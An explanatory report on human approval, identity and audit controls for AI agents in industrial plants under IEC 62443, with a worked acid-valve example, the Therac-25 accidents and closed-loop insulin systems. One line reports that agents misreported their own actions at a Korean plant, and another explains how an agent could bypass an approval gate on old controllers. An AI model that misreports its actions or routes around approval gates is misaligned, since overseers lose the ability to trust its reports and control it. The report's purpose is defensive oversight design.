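The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC, 2013) publishes the IEC 62443 series on the security of industrial automation. Part 3-3 covers whole control systems, and part 4-2 covers their components. The requirements depend on which of four security levels applies. Level 1 protects against casual or accidental misuse, and level 4 protects against well-funded attackers who know industrial systems. These levels, which are unrelated to the Purdue levels, describe the capabilities a system must have. The plant's owner decides how much protection each part of the plant needs.

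In the series, a "user" can be a person, a software process or a device. An AI agent is a software process, so it needs no new category. The requirements most relevant to agents start to apply at different levels.

| What the control system must be able to do | From security level |
|---|---|
| Identify and authenticate people | 1 |
| Record security events with their time, source and result | 1 |
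| Identify and authenticate software processes | 2 |
| Enforce permissions for software as well as people | 2 |
| Give each software process its own identity | 3 |
| Combine records in one central trail with matching times | 3 |
| Establish which person took an action | 3 |
| Establish which software process or device took an action | 4 |
| Require dual approval for actions with serious effects | 4 |
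| Keep audit records on media that nobody can overwrite | 4 |

Authentication checks that a user is who or what it claims to be. Authorisation then checks whether that user may perform the requested operation. The standard applies two principles to authorisation. Least privilege means giving each user only the permissions it needs, and segregation of duties means dividing a sensitive task so that nobody can complete it alone.

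An agent does not need its own identity at level 2. The control system must identify software processes, but several of them may share an identity. A summary table in O'Reilly's *Cybersecurity of Industrial Systems* likewise lists unique identities for software only at levels 3 and 4. For many plants, the agencies' advice to give an AI a distinct identity is therefore stricter than what the standard requires.

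Non-repudiation means that a user can't credibly deny having done something. Digital signatures and timestamps are common ways to achieve it. At level 3, the system must be able to establish that a particular person approved a command, but it doesn't have to do the same for the program that sent the command until level 4. An investigator at a level-3 plant might therefore know who clicked "Approve" but have weaker evidence about which agent acted.

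From level 2, the standard also requires that the system be able to refuse access from an untrusted network unless someone in an assigned role approves the request. This would apply to an agent that runs on a cloud service and connects to the plant from outside. The person approves only the connection, so the agent could then send a thousand commands without further approval, much as it could after an "always allow" click.

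The standard is old and is being revised. In June 2024, CENELEC, the European body for electrical standards, approved a project to amend the European edition, *EN IEC 62443-3-3:2019/prAA*. Its draft amendment to part 4-2, *EN IEC 62443-4-2:2019/prAA:2026* (CENELEC, 2026), is meant to align the requirements with the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, a law on the security of digital products. The draft still refers to the 2019 European edition of part 3-3 and still counts people, software processes and devices as users. In a companion document on internet-connected industrial equipment, IEC (2025) mentions that the drafting committee is revising parts of the series for emerging technologies. An agent's owner should expect the level table above to change.

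### Two approvals and the emergency exception

IEC 62443-3-3 lists dual approval in clause 6.3 as the fourth enhancement to SR 2.1, the requirement on authorisation. It covers actions that could seriously affect the industrial process. Only security level 4 requires it, so a plant can meet levels 1 to 3 without being able to require a second approval.

Certified components may not provide dual approval. The Civil Infrastructure Platform (CIP), an open-source Linux base for industrial products, passed the main authorisation requirement in an assessment against part 4-2, but the assessment lists dual approval as not applicable. This is understandable because a general platform contains no information about which commands could endanger a process. The maker of the finished control software has to add the second approval.

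The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) includes a similar control, called dual authorization, in SP 800-53, its catalogue of security and privacy controls. IEC ties dual approval to the seriousness of the effect on a process, while NIST lets each organisation list the commands that need it. NIST's main concern is insider threats, and it suggests rotating the duty among staff to make collusion less likely. It also advises organisations to consider the risk of requiring two approvals when public or environmental safety depends on an immediate response.

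With an AI agent, the second person mostly guards against the first person's mistakes. How well this works depends on whether they use separate evidence. Suppose that 5% of an agent's bad requests come with a false reading that would mislead anyone, and that each approver independently misses 10% of the remaining bad requests. The share of bad requests that get through is then:

one approver: 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.10 = 14.5%

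two approvers: 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.10² ≈ 6.0%

three approvers: 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.10³ ≈ 5.1%

Adding a second approver reduces errors substantially, but adding a third barely helps, because almost every remaining error comes from the false reading. At that point, a second sensor would prevent more errors than another approver. The calculation also favors dual approval by assuming that neither approver checks less carefully because someone else is checking too.

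Because IEC counts software processes as users, a plant's own rule should state that both approvers must be people. Otherwise, someone could configure a second agent as the second approver, and two agents built on the same model might well make the same mistake.

IEC 62443-3-3 requires that authentication not hinder emergency actions, and it makes exceptions for operator workstations in its rules on locked screens and failed logins. The same reasoning applies to approvals. An operator who wants to stop a runaway reaction shouldn't have to find a colleague first. A plant can, for example, require two approvals to open a fuel valve and none to close it. The safe direction depends on the valve, and closing a cooling-water valve is usually more dangerous than opening it.

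### Shared accounts and old controllers

All of this assumes that a plant's staff know who is logged in, and often they don't. *Adapting Zero Trust Principles to Operational Technology* (CISA, 2026), a guide from CISA and four other US departments and agencies dated 29 April 2026, covers how plants can adopt zero trust. This approach to security checks identity and context each time someone seeks access, and does not trust users just because they are already inside the network. The guide is mainly for US government organisations. Its discussion of remote access uses "agents" to mean monitoring programs on computers, but several of its points also matter for AI agents.

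Operators in some plants share one privileged account, and IEC 62443-3-3 permits identification by role for groups such as control-room staff. This is convenient when a shift of four people uses the same screens, but it undermines dual approval, because if both approvals come from the account "control room", one person may have given both. Until the plant can replace the equipment, it could ask the second approver to use a badge reader or a key switch. CISA notes that physical access is already a common second factor in existing plants.

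Approval is harder to enforce on old controllers. Most plant networks run without authentication or encryption, so a controller may obey a valid command from any computer that can reach it. An agent can therefore skip an approval gate on a server unless the plant blocks every other route to the controller. On newer equipment, the owner can grant permission to read or write individual data points within a controller, so an agent could be allowed to read twenty sensors but change only one valve.

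Such equipment often keeps minimal logs, and CISA recommends sending records of privileged sessions out of the plant network by a route that gives no access back in. An agent that has gone wrong inside the network then cannot reach those records either.

The guide treats emergency access as non-negotiable. It recommends documented procedures and, where needed, "break-glass" accounts, which bypass the usual restrictions for a limited time under strict auditing. No AI agent should hold the password to such an account, because it could then declare an emergency and approve its own command.

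CISA also describes management of change, a formal procedure that plants use before altering equipment or software. Reviewers from several disciplines examine the change, including its engineering, its effect on safety and the disruption it might cause. A manager then authorises it, and staff take a full backup immediately before and after making it. The procedure is far too slow for a request to open a valve during a shift, but it is well suited to deciding beforehand which commands an agent may send and within what limits.

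### An agent asks to open an acid valve

For example, an agent might help a wastewater plant keep its water close to neutral before discharging it. The pH has risen to 9.2, which is too alkaline, and the agent proposes opening acid valve V-12 to 30% for five minutes. Nobody can remove the acid once it is in the tank, and too much could damage pipes downstream, so the plant requires two approvals for this command.

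First, the agent identifies itself to the approval gate as `ai-dosing-01`, an account that no person or other program uses. The gate authenticates the account, which establishes that the request came from that agent, but not yet that the request is sensible.

The gate then checks the agent's role. `ai-dosing-01` may read the pH, the tank level and the acid flow, and it may request that V-12 open by up to 40% for no more than ten minutes. It may not write to the controller. The gate would reject a request for a different valve, or for 60%, without asking a person to review it.

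The request goes to a shift operator and a process engineer, who log in with their own accounts at different workstations. Neither gave the agent its task. Each sees the exact command and the agent's reason for it, next to readings taken directly from the instruments. Two pH probes agree to within 0.1, the tank is 62% full and the mixer is running. The operator approves after 55 seconds and the engineer after two and a half minutes. The valve would have stayed shut if either had refused or if ten minutes had passed without both approvals.

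Just before execution, the gate rereads the instruments, compares the command with the approved version, and then sends the command to the controller. A separate interlock, which neither approval can override, keeps V-12 closed whenever the mixer is off, because unmixed acid could collect at the bottom of the tank. The interlock performs one of the functions that the UK's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) lists for plant control systems, which is to prevent automatic or manual actions that could start a hazard.

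After valve V-12 opens, the gate reads the valve's position and the acid flow. Any operator or the agent can close the valve at once without approval. If the flow meter showed twice the expected rate, more acid would flow while they waited for two people to approve the closure.

The gate writes the record itself, because agents can misreport their own actions, as they did at the Korean plant.

| Field | Entry |
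|---|---|
| Time | 10:04:42 |
| Source | `ai-dosing-01`, through `approval-gate-1` |
| Category | Control system event |
| Type | Valve command |
| Event ID | 48213 |
| Result | Executed |
| Task assigned by | `supervisor-02`, 06:00: keep pH between 7 and 8.5 |
| Agent version | Model, instructions and tool versions in use |
| Exact command | V-12 from 0% to 30%, close after 5 minutes |
| Agent's reason | pH above 8.5 for 12 minutes |
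| Readings shown to approvers | pH 9.2 and 9.1, tank 62% full, mixer on |
| Request made and expiry | 10:02:10, expires 10:12:10 |
| First approval | `operator-17`, workstation 3, 10:03:05 |
| Second approval | `engineer-04`, workstation 8, 10:04:40 |
| Checks before execution | Command unchanged, readings within limits, interlock clear |
| Readings afterwards | Valve at 30%, acid flow as expected, pH 8.3 at 10:10 |

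IEC 62443-3-3 calls for audit records to include the time, source, category, type, event ID and result. From those six fields, an investigator could learn that `ai-dosing-01` caused V-12 to be opened at 10:04:42, but not why, who agreed, or what the approvers saw. The remaining fields record those details, which are needed to attribute the action.

The source field has two names because the gate sends the command, so the controller's own log will show `approval-gate-1` for every agent in the plant. Only the shared event ID connects that entry to the agent and the approvers. The clocks must also agree. If the controller's clock runs three minutes slow, its log will show the valve opening before the engineer approved it. IEC requires timestamps from level 2 and synchronised clocks from level 3.

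The plant also has to decide what V-12 does if the gate fails while the valve is open. IEC 62443-3-3 has a related requirement that a system be able to set its outputs to a predefined state if a cyberattack prevents normal operation. The owner can choose to cut the power to the output, hold the last good value or apply a fixed value. Holding the last value would be a poor choice for V-12 because acid would keep flowing. A fixed value of 0% would close the valve. The controller should also time the five minutes itself, so that the valve still closes if the gate has crashed.

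### Who answers for a delegated command

The record above names the agent, the person who assigned its task and the two approvers. If the acid damages the pipes, the plant still has to work out which of them is responsible, because IEC 62443-3-3 only provides evidence of who or what took an action. An agent can't be disciplined, sued or retrained in the way an employee can.

Delegation makes the problem harder. Suppose an operator tells an agent to keep the pH in range overnight, then leaves to deal with a broken pump. At 3:00 the agent opens the valve under a standing permission, without needing approval. If it used the operator's account, non-repudiation controls make the log strong evidence that the operator opened the valve, which is false. If it used its own account, the log is accurate but doesn't show on whose behalf the agent acted. The plant needs to record both identities, along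 with the task and the limits the operator set. Even then, the operator could reasonably say that an engineer chose the limits, and the engineer could reasonably say that the vendor changed the model last week.

Permission checks can also fail when one user acts for another. An operator may have authority over tank A only, while the agent serves the whole site and may request changes to tanks A and B. If the operator asks the agent to dose tank B and the gate checks only the agent's role, the request passes even though it exceeds the operator's authority. The gate should check both sets of permissions and allow only requests that both permit.

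CISA and ASD's ACSC say that humans are ultimately responsible for functional safety, and they advise owners to define the roles of everyone involved to avoid confusion over liability after an incident. The agencies don't assign responsibility among the operator, the engineer and the vendor.

One certification scheme assigns responsibility more definitely, but only to the organisation. To be eligible for ISASecure's *Automation and Control System Security Assurance (ACSSA) Certification* (2026), which covers part 3-3 and three other parts of the series at a working site, an owner must be fully accountable for managing, operating and maintaining all the hardware and software in the control system. That condition would cover an agent installed there, like any other software. The scheme does not decide legal liability, but an owner seeking certification could not leave responsibility for the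 agent to the vendor. Inside the company, the most practical place to name a responsible person is the document that permits the agent to act. For V-12, that document could make the process engineer answerable for the 40% limit and the approvers answerable for checking each request against the readings on their screens.

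## The Therac-25 radiation overdoses

The people who approved the agent's acid valve requests could check them against readings from two pH probes. Operators of the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine of the 1980s, had only the machine's own dose display. In at least three accidents, that display showed little or no radiation after a massive overdose. The machine's software was conventional, not AI, and one programmer had written it over several years. The case is relevant because a person had to approve each treatment by pressing a key before it could start.

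*An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) reconstructs the events from lawsuits, letters and government records. The manufacturer, the state-owned Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), installed 11 of the machines, five in the United States and six in Canada. Six patients are known to have received massive overdoses between June 1985 and January 1987.

### Two beams and one turntable

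The Therac-25 accelerated electrons to treat tumours. For shallow tumours, it used the electrons directly, and magnets swept the narrow beam from side to side to spread it over a safe area. For deeper tumours, it fired the electrons at a target that produced X-rays, and a cone-shaped filter evened out the X-ray beam. The filter absorbed so much radiation that X-ray mode needed about 100 times the electron current of electron mode.

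A rotating turntable moved the right equipment into the beam's path for each mode. In a third position, it held a mirror and a light for lining up the patient, and the beam was supposed to stay off. The main hazard was that the machine could produce the current for X-rays while the target and filter were out of the beam's path.

AECL's earlier model, the Therac-20, had mechanical interlocks and separate circuits that monitored the spreading of the beam. AECL replaced many of these with software checks on the Therac-25. In its March 1983 safety analysis, AECL excluded programming errors and put the probability that the computer would select the wrong mode at 4 × 10⁻⁹, without justifying the number.

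### The first accident in Tyler, Texas

On 21 March 1986, a man came to the East Texas Cancer Center in Tyler for his ninth treatment after having a tumour removed from his back. He was prescribed 180 rads (a unit of absorbed radiation) of electrons. He lay face down on the table, and the operator left the shielded room and sat at the console outside.

The operator typed "x" for X-rays when she meant "e" for electrons, a common slip because most patients received X-rays. She noticed the mistake, moved the cursor up, corrected the letter and pressed the return key several times to keep the other values. The screen displayed "verified" and then "beam ready". She pressed B to turn the beam on.

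After a moment the machine stopped and displayed "Malfunction 54". A sheet on the machine's side defined this as "dose input 2", and the hospital had no document that explained it further. An AECL technician later testified that it meant the dose was either too high or too low. Leveson's *Medical Devices*, an appendix to her book *Safeware*, adds that these messages were meant only for AECL's internal development.

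The display showed that 6 of the 202 units of radiation the operator had requested had been delivered, which looked like an underdose of 97%. It also labelled the stop a "treatment pause". The more serious kind of stop, a "treatment suspend", required her to reset the whole machine, but after a pause she could continue by pressing a single key, P for "proceed". She pressed it, and the machine stopped again with the same message and low reading.

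The patient had felt something like an electric shock, or hot coffee on his back. He was getting up to find help when the second burst hit his arm. The operator could not see or hear him because the video monitor was unplugged and the audio monitor was broken. She learned something was wrong when he pounded on the door. A doctor saw the reddened skin and suspected an electric shock. Staff kept treating other patients with the machine that day.

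Later simulations indicated that the man may have received 16,500 to 25,000 rads, about 90 to 140 times the prescribed dose, on a spot about a centimetre across. He lost the use of his left arm and both legs, and died of complications five months later.

### Why the correction only half worked

The cause was a race condition, an error that appears only when parts of a program running at the same time act in an unlucky order. One part of the Therac-25's software positioned the turntable, and another set up the beam. Setting the beam's magnets took about eight seconds, and the software was supposed to watch for edits throughout. Because of a programming mistake, it stopped watching after the first of several short delays within those eight seconds. The accident then unfolded like this:

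1. The operator entered "x" and moved to the bottom of the screen, and the software began to set up the beam for X-rays.
2. Within eight seconds she went back, changed "x" to "e" and returned to the bottom.
3. The part that controlled the turntable picked up the change and moved the turntable to the electron position.
4. The part that controlled the beam missed the change and kept the settings for X-rays.
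5. Nothing in the software compared the two, so the console displayed "beam ready".

The patient received a narrow beam at the much higher current. Practiced operators were more likely to trigger the error, because a slow typist would not have finished the edit in time. Leveson and Turner base this explanation on AECL's account to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and note that it leaves some questions open.

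### Doses and outcomes in the six accidents

A typical single treatment is about 200 rads. A dash in the table means that Leveson and Turner give no figure.

| Place and date | Prescribed dose (rads) | Estimated dose (rads) | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marietta, Georgia, June 1985 | – | 15,000–20,000, once or twice | Lost a breast and the use of an arm |
| Hamilton, Ontario, July 1985 | – | 13,000–17,000 | Severe hip damage; died of cancer in November |
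| Yakima, Washington, December 1985 | – | – | Chronic skin ulcer; minor disability after surgery |
| Tyler, March 1986 | 180 | 16,500–25,000 | Died of complications after five months |
| Tyler, April 1986 | – | About 25,000 in AECL's test | Died of the overdose after three weeks |
| Yakima, January 1987 | 86 | 8,000–10,000 | Died of complications in April; already had terminal cancer |

The doses are uncertain because clinics that recreated the fault got very different results on different machines. Three of the six patients died from the overdose or its complications, although the last of them would have died soon anyway.

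The 1987 accident had a different cause. Before treatment, the operator had turned the turntable to the mirror position to check the patient's alignment. During setup, a software routine ran hundreds of times and added one to a counter on each pass. The software checked the turntable only if the counter was above zero. But the counter could hold only the values 0 to 255, so on every 256th pass it returned to zero and the software skipped the check. The operator gave the "set" command when the counter was at zero, and the beam came on with the mirror in its path. If the command arrives at a random point, the chance of this is 1 in 256, or about 0.4%.

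Faults this rare are hard to find through testing or experience. The Tyler centre had treated more than 500 patients in two years before its first accident, and Leveson writes that the software worked tens of thousands of times before it overdosed anyone. AECL took this reliability as evidence of safety.

### Why neither approval nor monitoring could prevent the harm

When the Tyler operator pressed B to turn on the beam, the prescription on her screen was correct. Any competent operator would have answered yes to an extra question such as "Deliver 180 rads of electrons?", and so would a second approver at the same screen. The error was in the machine's settings, which the screen didn't show.

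Pressing the P key to continue was another approval step, and refusing would have spared the patient the second burst. But the operator had a reason to continue, because a reading of 6 units out of 202 made it seem that the patient had missed nearly all of his treatment. The reading was low because the radiation had saturated the ion chambers that measured the beam, exceeding what they could measure. In the 1987 accident, no ion chamber was in the beam's path, because nobody expected a beam with the mirror in place. The console showed only the 7 rads from two earlier test exposures, and that operator also pressed P.

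Operators had also learned to expect harmless stops. At one clinic, a therapist reported an average of 40 dose-rate faults on some days. *The Operator Interface*, a sidebar to Leveson and Turner's article, describes an operator from one of the accidents testifying that she had become insensitive to malfunctions and that her training had led her to understand that an overdose was virtually impossible. The software allowed five presses of P before it forced a reset. In Hamilton, the operator tried five times in a row, and the display showed "no dose" each time.

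Watching the patient more closely would not have been enough either. The Tyler dose took less than a second, too little time for anyone to respond, and no one can remove radiation once the body has absorbed it.

The second Tyler accident, on 11 April, shows how little monitoring could do. The same operator made the same quick correction, but this time the intercom worked. She heard a loud noise and rushed into the room when she heard the patient moaning. He had felt "fire" on the side of his face, and he died three weeks later with radiation damage to his brain.

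The Therac-25 overdoses were irreversible and came from a hazard nobody could observe, a combination that calls for an interlock or a prohibition under the scheme set out earlier. The Therac-20 is unusually direct evidence that an interlock works. Frank Borger, a physicist at the University of Chicago, had noticed that his Therac-20 blew fuses and tripped breakers, sometimes three times a week, whenever a new class of students started using it. The students made many mistakes and corrected them in unusual ways. After the Tyler accidents, he found that the Therac-20 contained the same software error. Its protective circuits kept the beam off, so the error was only a nuisance.

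### How AECL explained the injuries

The first patient, in Marietta, told the technician "You burned me", and the technician replied that this was impossible. The hospital's physicist, Tim Still, asked AECL whether the machine could produce an electron beam without spreading it. Three days later, AECL's engineers told him it could not. The machine's data printout was switched off during the treatment, so the hospital had no paper record to check.

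After the Hamilton accident, AECL suspected one of the small switches that sensed the turntable's position. Its engineers could not reproduce the failure, but they changed the switch design and claimed that safety had improved by a factor of at least 100,000. When a patient in Yakima developed striped burns that December, the staff ruled out a machine fault partly because of this claim. They considered whether her heating pad had caused the burns, and X-rayed it to compare its wires with the stripes. AECL wrote to them that neither a malfunction nor an operator error could have caused the injury.

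AECL's engineers gave the Tyler centre much the same answer in March 1986 and suggested an electrical fault. The centre's physicist, Fritz Hager, said they also told him they knew of no earlier overexposures. An independent firm found no electrical fault, and the centre put the machine back into use on 7 April, four days before the second accident.

Hospitals could not easily compare cases. At the time, US rules required manufacturers and importers, but not hospitals, to report serious injuries. Congress extended the duty to hospitals in 1990.

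### How a physicist reproduced the fault

Hager took the machine out of service at once and worked with the operator, who remembered exactly what she had typed. They eventually made "Malfunction 54" appear and found that it depended on how quickly they edited the prescription. Hager needed practice to type fast enough to trigger it at will. The next day, an AECL engineer said he couldn't reproduce the error, and succeeded only after Hager told him to type faster.

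Hager's first reading, about 804 rads, was too low because his ion chamber had saturated. After adjusting his method, he put the dose at more than 4,000 rads. AECL then measured 25,000 rads.

An ordinary log of the first Tyler accident would have shown only that the operator approved electrons, that the machine delivered 6 units and that she chose to continue after a warning. An investigator might well have blamed her. Finding the real cause would have required a record of the timing of each keystroke, the turntable's position and the settings actually sent to the beam. Leveson and Turner point out that without a record of the software's internal state, nobody can tell a false sensor reading from a wrong command or a brief hardware failure. Users asked AECL for a printed audit trail in 1987, and the company replied that the computer had too little memory. It also refused to let them see the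 source code.

Better evidence in the 1987 case came from outside the computer, from a sheet of film that the operator had forgotten to remove from under the patient. The hospital's physicist exposed another sheet with the turntable in the mirror position, and the two appeared to match. AECL found the counter error after a week of checking the hardware. The causes of the first three accidents remain unproven, although an FDA official thought that the Hamilton overdose was probably caused by the same fault as the one in 1987.

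### What the corrective plan added

AECL's first remedy after the Tyler accidents was a letter telling hospitals to remove the cap from the cursor-up key and tape its contacts open. The FDA objected that the letter did not describe the defect or its dangers. The agency declared the machine defective and demanded a corrective plan, which went through five revisions.

AECL's quality assurance manager said that the changes already planned after Tyler would have prevented the 1987 accident, had the company installed them by then. The FDA was not satisfied. In February 1987 it required a hardware interlock on the turntable and asked AECL to recommend that hospitals stop routine treatment, which they could resume only after the repairs. The final plan, dated 21 July 1987, included these changes:

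| Change | Does it rely on the operator? |
|---|---|
| A hardware circuit stops the beam after one excessive pulse | No |
| An interlock requires the target and filter to be in place for X-rays | No |
| The beam cannot start with the turntable in the mirror position or between positions | No |
| Software also stops the beam after one excessive pulse | No, but it relies on the software |
| Any dose-related fault requires the operator to re-enter the whole prescription | Partly |
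| A separate sensor displays the turntable's exact position | Yes |
| Fault messages have a clear meaning | Yes |

Under the old design, the machine stopped only after three high readings in a row, which took about 0.3 seconds. The new circuit still lets one pulse through, so it limits an overdose but doesn't prevent one. The other two hardware measures keep the beam off in the first place.

A later safety review called for more interlocks, independent of the computer, to check beam spreading and energy selection. The reviewers had found no errors in the code controlling these functions, but it was too complex for them to trust. At least one clinic, in Vancouver, had added its own interlock without waiting for AECL. This interlock checked the machine's electron current, and AECL called it redundant.

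Besides the missing interlocks, Leveson and Turner criticise AECL's programming practices, its unrealistic risk estimates and its failure to follow up reports of injuries. But the software error would not have harmed the Tyler patients if AECL had kept the Therac-20's protective circuits. This lesson has not been fully learned. In the 2017 article *The Therac-25*, Leveson writes that where engineers still use hardware backups, software often controls them.

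An interlock can only block the conditions its designers anticipated. If a doctor had written 280 rads instead of 180, the turntable and the beam would still have matched, and the machine would have delivered the wrong dose as instructed. An operator with the patient's treatment plan could catch that error before pressing B, because both numbers would be visible.

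## Medical devices that adjust treatment without approval of each dose

An operator had to press a key before the Therac-25 delivered each treatment. Some newer medical devices change a patient's treatment hundreds of times a day without anyone approving each change. An automated insulin system, for example, reads the patient's glucose every few minutes and raises or lowers the flow of insulin from a pump. People still make important decisions about the treatment, many of them before the device starts.

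The main US document on closed-loop devices is the FDA's *Technical Considerations for Medical Devices with Physiologic Closed-Loop Control Technology* (2023). It covers ventilators that adjust oxygen, anaesthesia machines, and systems that control blood pressure, body temperature or glucose. Manufacturers don't have to follow its recommendations and may use another approach that satisfies the law.

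### Sensor, algorithm and actuator

In a closed-loop device, a sensor takes a reading from the patient, a control algorithm compares it with a target and calculates a change in treatment, and an actuator, such as a pump, makes the change. The sensor then measures the patient's response, and the cycle repeats. The FDA expects such devices to make treatment more consistent, save staff from routine adjustments and act where a person would be too slow.

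The sensor often measures a substitute for the quantity that matters. A device that gives oxygen to newborns should control the oxygen in arterial blood, but it may have to rely on a pulse oximeter, which estimates that level through the skin. The FDA warns that a sensor accurate enough to use on its own may not be accurate enough for a device that adjusts treatment automatically. An algorithm may act on an odd reading when a nurse could look at the baby before changing anything.

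Engineers can build the algorithm from a mathematical model of the patient, from rules in clinical guidelines, or with machine learning. Even a simple dosing rule can cause problems if researchers tested it with one adjustment an hour and the device applies it every five minutes. The device may then increase a dose again before the body has responded to the first increase.

The guidance gives no specific recommendations on machine learning and advises manufacturers to discuss their plans with the agency. It does call for a description of the model, how it was trained, and how well the patients in the data represent those who will use the device, but it sets no test that a learned algorithm has to pass. The FDA has also sought comments on a discussion paper about robotic medical devices with autonomous functions, according to a related item in the American Hospital Association's *FDA issues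 most serious recall for certain glucose monitor sensors* (2026), but a discussion paper sets no requirements.

The guidance relies heavily on IEC 60601-1-10, an international standard for developing closed-loop controllers. It takes its definition of fallback mode from the standard and cites the clauses on alarms, usability, logging and disturbances. A manufacturer can follow the standard or use an equivalent method. The standard also covers how engineers specify a loop's response. Suppose a device has to raise a patient's blood pressure from 60 to 80. If the pressure reaches 88 on the way, the extra 8 is the overshoot. The settling time is how long the pressure takes to reach and stay close to 80, and any remaining gap is the steady-state deviation.

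### Hazards from the patient, the device and the user

The FDA asks manufacturers to look for hazards in the patient, the device and the way people use it. Patients respond differently to the same dose, and one patient's response can change with meals, movement, illness or another drug. Two devices can also interfere with each other. If one controls blood pressure and another controls the depth of anaesthesia, the anaesthetic may lower the blood pressure that the first device is meant to maintain.

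Device hazards include noisy readings, lost connections, delays, and a pump that delivers more or less than the algorithm specified. The final guidance also lists sensor failure and calibration drift. Medtronic and GE had asked for these additions, according to *FDA updates physiologic closed-loop control final guidance with industry feedback* (Al-Faruque, 2023). A manufacturer that builds an existing sensor into a loop should also check that sensor's recall history.

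Other problems arise because users monitor the device instead of adjusting treatment themselves. They may trust its output without checking it, look at it less often, lose track of the patient's condition or forget how to adjust treatment manually. Operators in highly automated plants have the same problems.

A device that adjusts treatment well can hide a patient's decline. Suppose a ventilator raises the oxygen it supplies from 30% to 60% over an afternoon and holds the patient's blood oxygen at 94% throughout. The rising oxygen supply is the warning sign that the patient's lungs are getting worse, but the low-oxygen alarm never sounds because the blood oxygen reading never falls. The FDA therefore recommends that the screen show how much treatment the device is giving and has given, with alarms where necessary.

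### Limits, fallback and taking over

Closed-loop devices can have automatic guards much like those at the Korean air-handling plant. The FDA suggests limits on the amount delivered, the total over time and the rate of change. The total should include any drug already given that has not yet taken effect. Otherwise, a device could keep adding doses while earlier ones were still taking effect.

In one FDA example of a fallback mode, a drug pump whose sensor has come loose can continue at a preset rate and alert the user. Stopping would not always be safer, since a patient may depend on the drug to keep blood pressure up. To take over, the user needs to know how much drug the pump has delivered, how the vital signs have changed, why the mode changed and how to fix the problem. When automatic control resumes, the device should prompt the user to enter any drug given by hand, which its count of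 the total dose would otherwise leave out.

A fallback mode that needs a person's help also has to meet the timing condition, so the FDA asks manufacturers to consider users' reaction time and training, and to verify that users can do the expected tasks. Manufacturers should also test whether users understand how the device enters and leaves each mode. Some mistakes appear only when people use the device in an operating theatre or at home, so the agency recommends that clinical studies record how users respond to real faults.

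### 288 decisions a day

Insulin is the hormone that lets the body take up glucose from the blood. People with type 1 diabetes make little or none of it and need to take it, as do some people with type 2 diabetes. Too little insulin lets glucose rise and can cause ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acids in the blood. Too much causes hypoglycaemia, or low glucose, which can lead to confusion, seizures and death.

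An automated insulin system connects a wearable glucose sensor to a pump that delivers insulin under the skin. Tidepool Loop is a phone app that controls such a pump. According to Innolitics, a firm that publishes summaries of FDA device records, the app predicts glucose up to six hours ahead from sensor readings, past insulin delivery, and the meals and exercise the user has entered. Every five minutes it can adjust or suspend the basal insulin, the small background flow a person needs even without eating.

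An insulin system that decides on a dose every five minutes makes 288 decisions a day. If each approval took 30 seconds, the user would spend 2 hours and 24 minutes a day approving doses, and 96 requests would arrive during eight hours of sleep.

Someone approving each dose would also have little to judge. Suppose a patient receives one unit of basal insulin an hour, and each unit lowers their glucose by 50 mg/dL (milligrams per decilitre). The pump then delivers about 0.08 units every five minutes. If the algorithm wrongly doubled the flow for one interval, the extra insulin would lower glucose by only about 4 mg/dL. If it did so for three hours, the extra three units would lower glucose by 150 mg/dL, enough to kill someone who started at a normal level. Someone reviewing the requests one at a time could easily approve all 36, so the system needs a limit on the total dose.

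People make other decisions in these systems:

| Decision | Who makes it | When |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the patient should use the system | Clinician | Before use |
| Initial settings, such as sensitivity to insulin | Clinician | Before use |
| Turning automatic control on or off | User | At any time |
| Adjusting basal insulin | Software | Up to 288 times a day |
| Entering the carbohydrates in a meal | User | At meals |
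| Giving a correction dose in Tidepool Loop | User, on the app's recommendation | When glucose is too high |

The settings deserve the most careful review because they affect every automatic dose that follows, so checking a setting once is more useful than checking hundreds of doses calculated from it. If one unit of insulin lowers a patient's glucose by 50 mg/dL but the clinician enters 25, the algorithm will calculate twice as much insulin as the patient needs to correct a high reading.

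Many current systems are hybrid, meaning they adjust basal insulin but rely on the user to report meals. One is the Omnipod 5, a pump worn on the skin that users can switch between manual and automated mode. The FDA (2025) cleared a version of its algorithm in December 2025. Meals are difficult to automate because injected insulin acts slowly, so insulin given after the sensor detects a rise in glucose will be late. The user knows about the meal beforehand and can report it before glucose rises.

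The user can also make mistakes. For someone who needs one unit of insulin for every 10 grams of carbohydrate, entering 90 grams for a 60-gram meal adds three unnecessary units at once, the same amount as three hours of doubled basal flow in the earlier example. Tidepool Loop changes the basal flow by itself but asks the user to confirm a correction dose, the extra insulin that brings down high glucose. Requiring approval here is sensible because correction doses are larger and less frequent than basal changes, and the user may know something relevant, such as a plan to go running.

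In August 2024 the FDA extended its approval of SmartAdjust, the automated dosing technology in the Omnipod 5, to cover type 2 diabetes as well as type 1 (American College of Physicians, 2024). The supporting study followed 289 people with type 2 diabetes for 13 weeks and compared their results with their results before they started using the system. This design is weaker than a randomised trial because people in a study may eat more carefully or pay more attention to their readings, and a comparison with their own past can't separate the effect of those changes from the effect of the algorithm.

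### Insulin cannot be withdrawn

Insulin already delivered continues to act after the pump stops. Typical fast-acting insulin starts to lower glucose about 15 minutes after it goes under the skin, has its strongest effect after one or two hours, and keeps working for several more.

Suppose a person has a glucose level of 150 mg/dL and two units of excess insulin under the skin. If each unit lowers glucose by 50 mg/dL, the excess will eventually bring it down to 50, well below 70, the usual threshold for hypoglycaemia. Suspending the pump for two hours would withhold two units of basal insulin, but this comes too late to cancel the excess, because much of the withheld insulin's effect would have come later. Eating sugar acts faster and can prevent the harm if someone notices in time.

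The sensor adds another delay because it measures glucose in the fluid around cells. Its reading can lag behind a blood test by up to 15 minutes, according to WTOP News' *What you should know about wearable glucose monitors in wake of recall* (2026). If blood glucose falls steadily by 2 mg/dL a minute, a 15-minute lag makes the reading 30 mg/dL too high. An alarm set at 70 mg/dL would sound when the person's blood glucose was already 40, and someone asleep might not respond.

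Software that predicts low glucose can act before the alarm would sound. Medtronic's pumps can use such an algorithm, and the FDA has a separate category for controllers that only suspend and resume insulin. Requiring approval for a suspension would be dangerous at night, just as it would be dangerous to require two people to approve closing an acid valve. Unlike the valve, which can stay shut, the pump has to resume delivery eventually, because a person who needs insulin will become ill without it. The system therefore also has to decide when to resume, and it relies on the sensor to do so.

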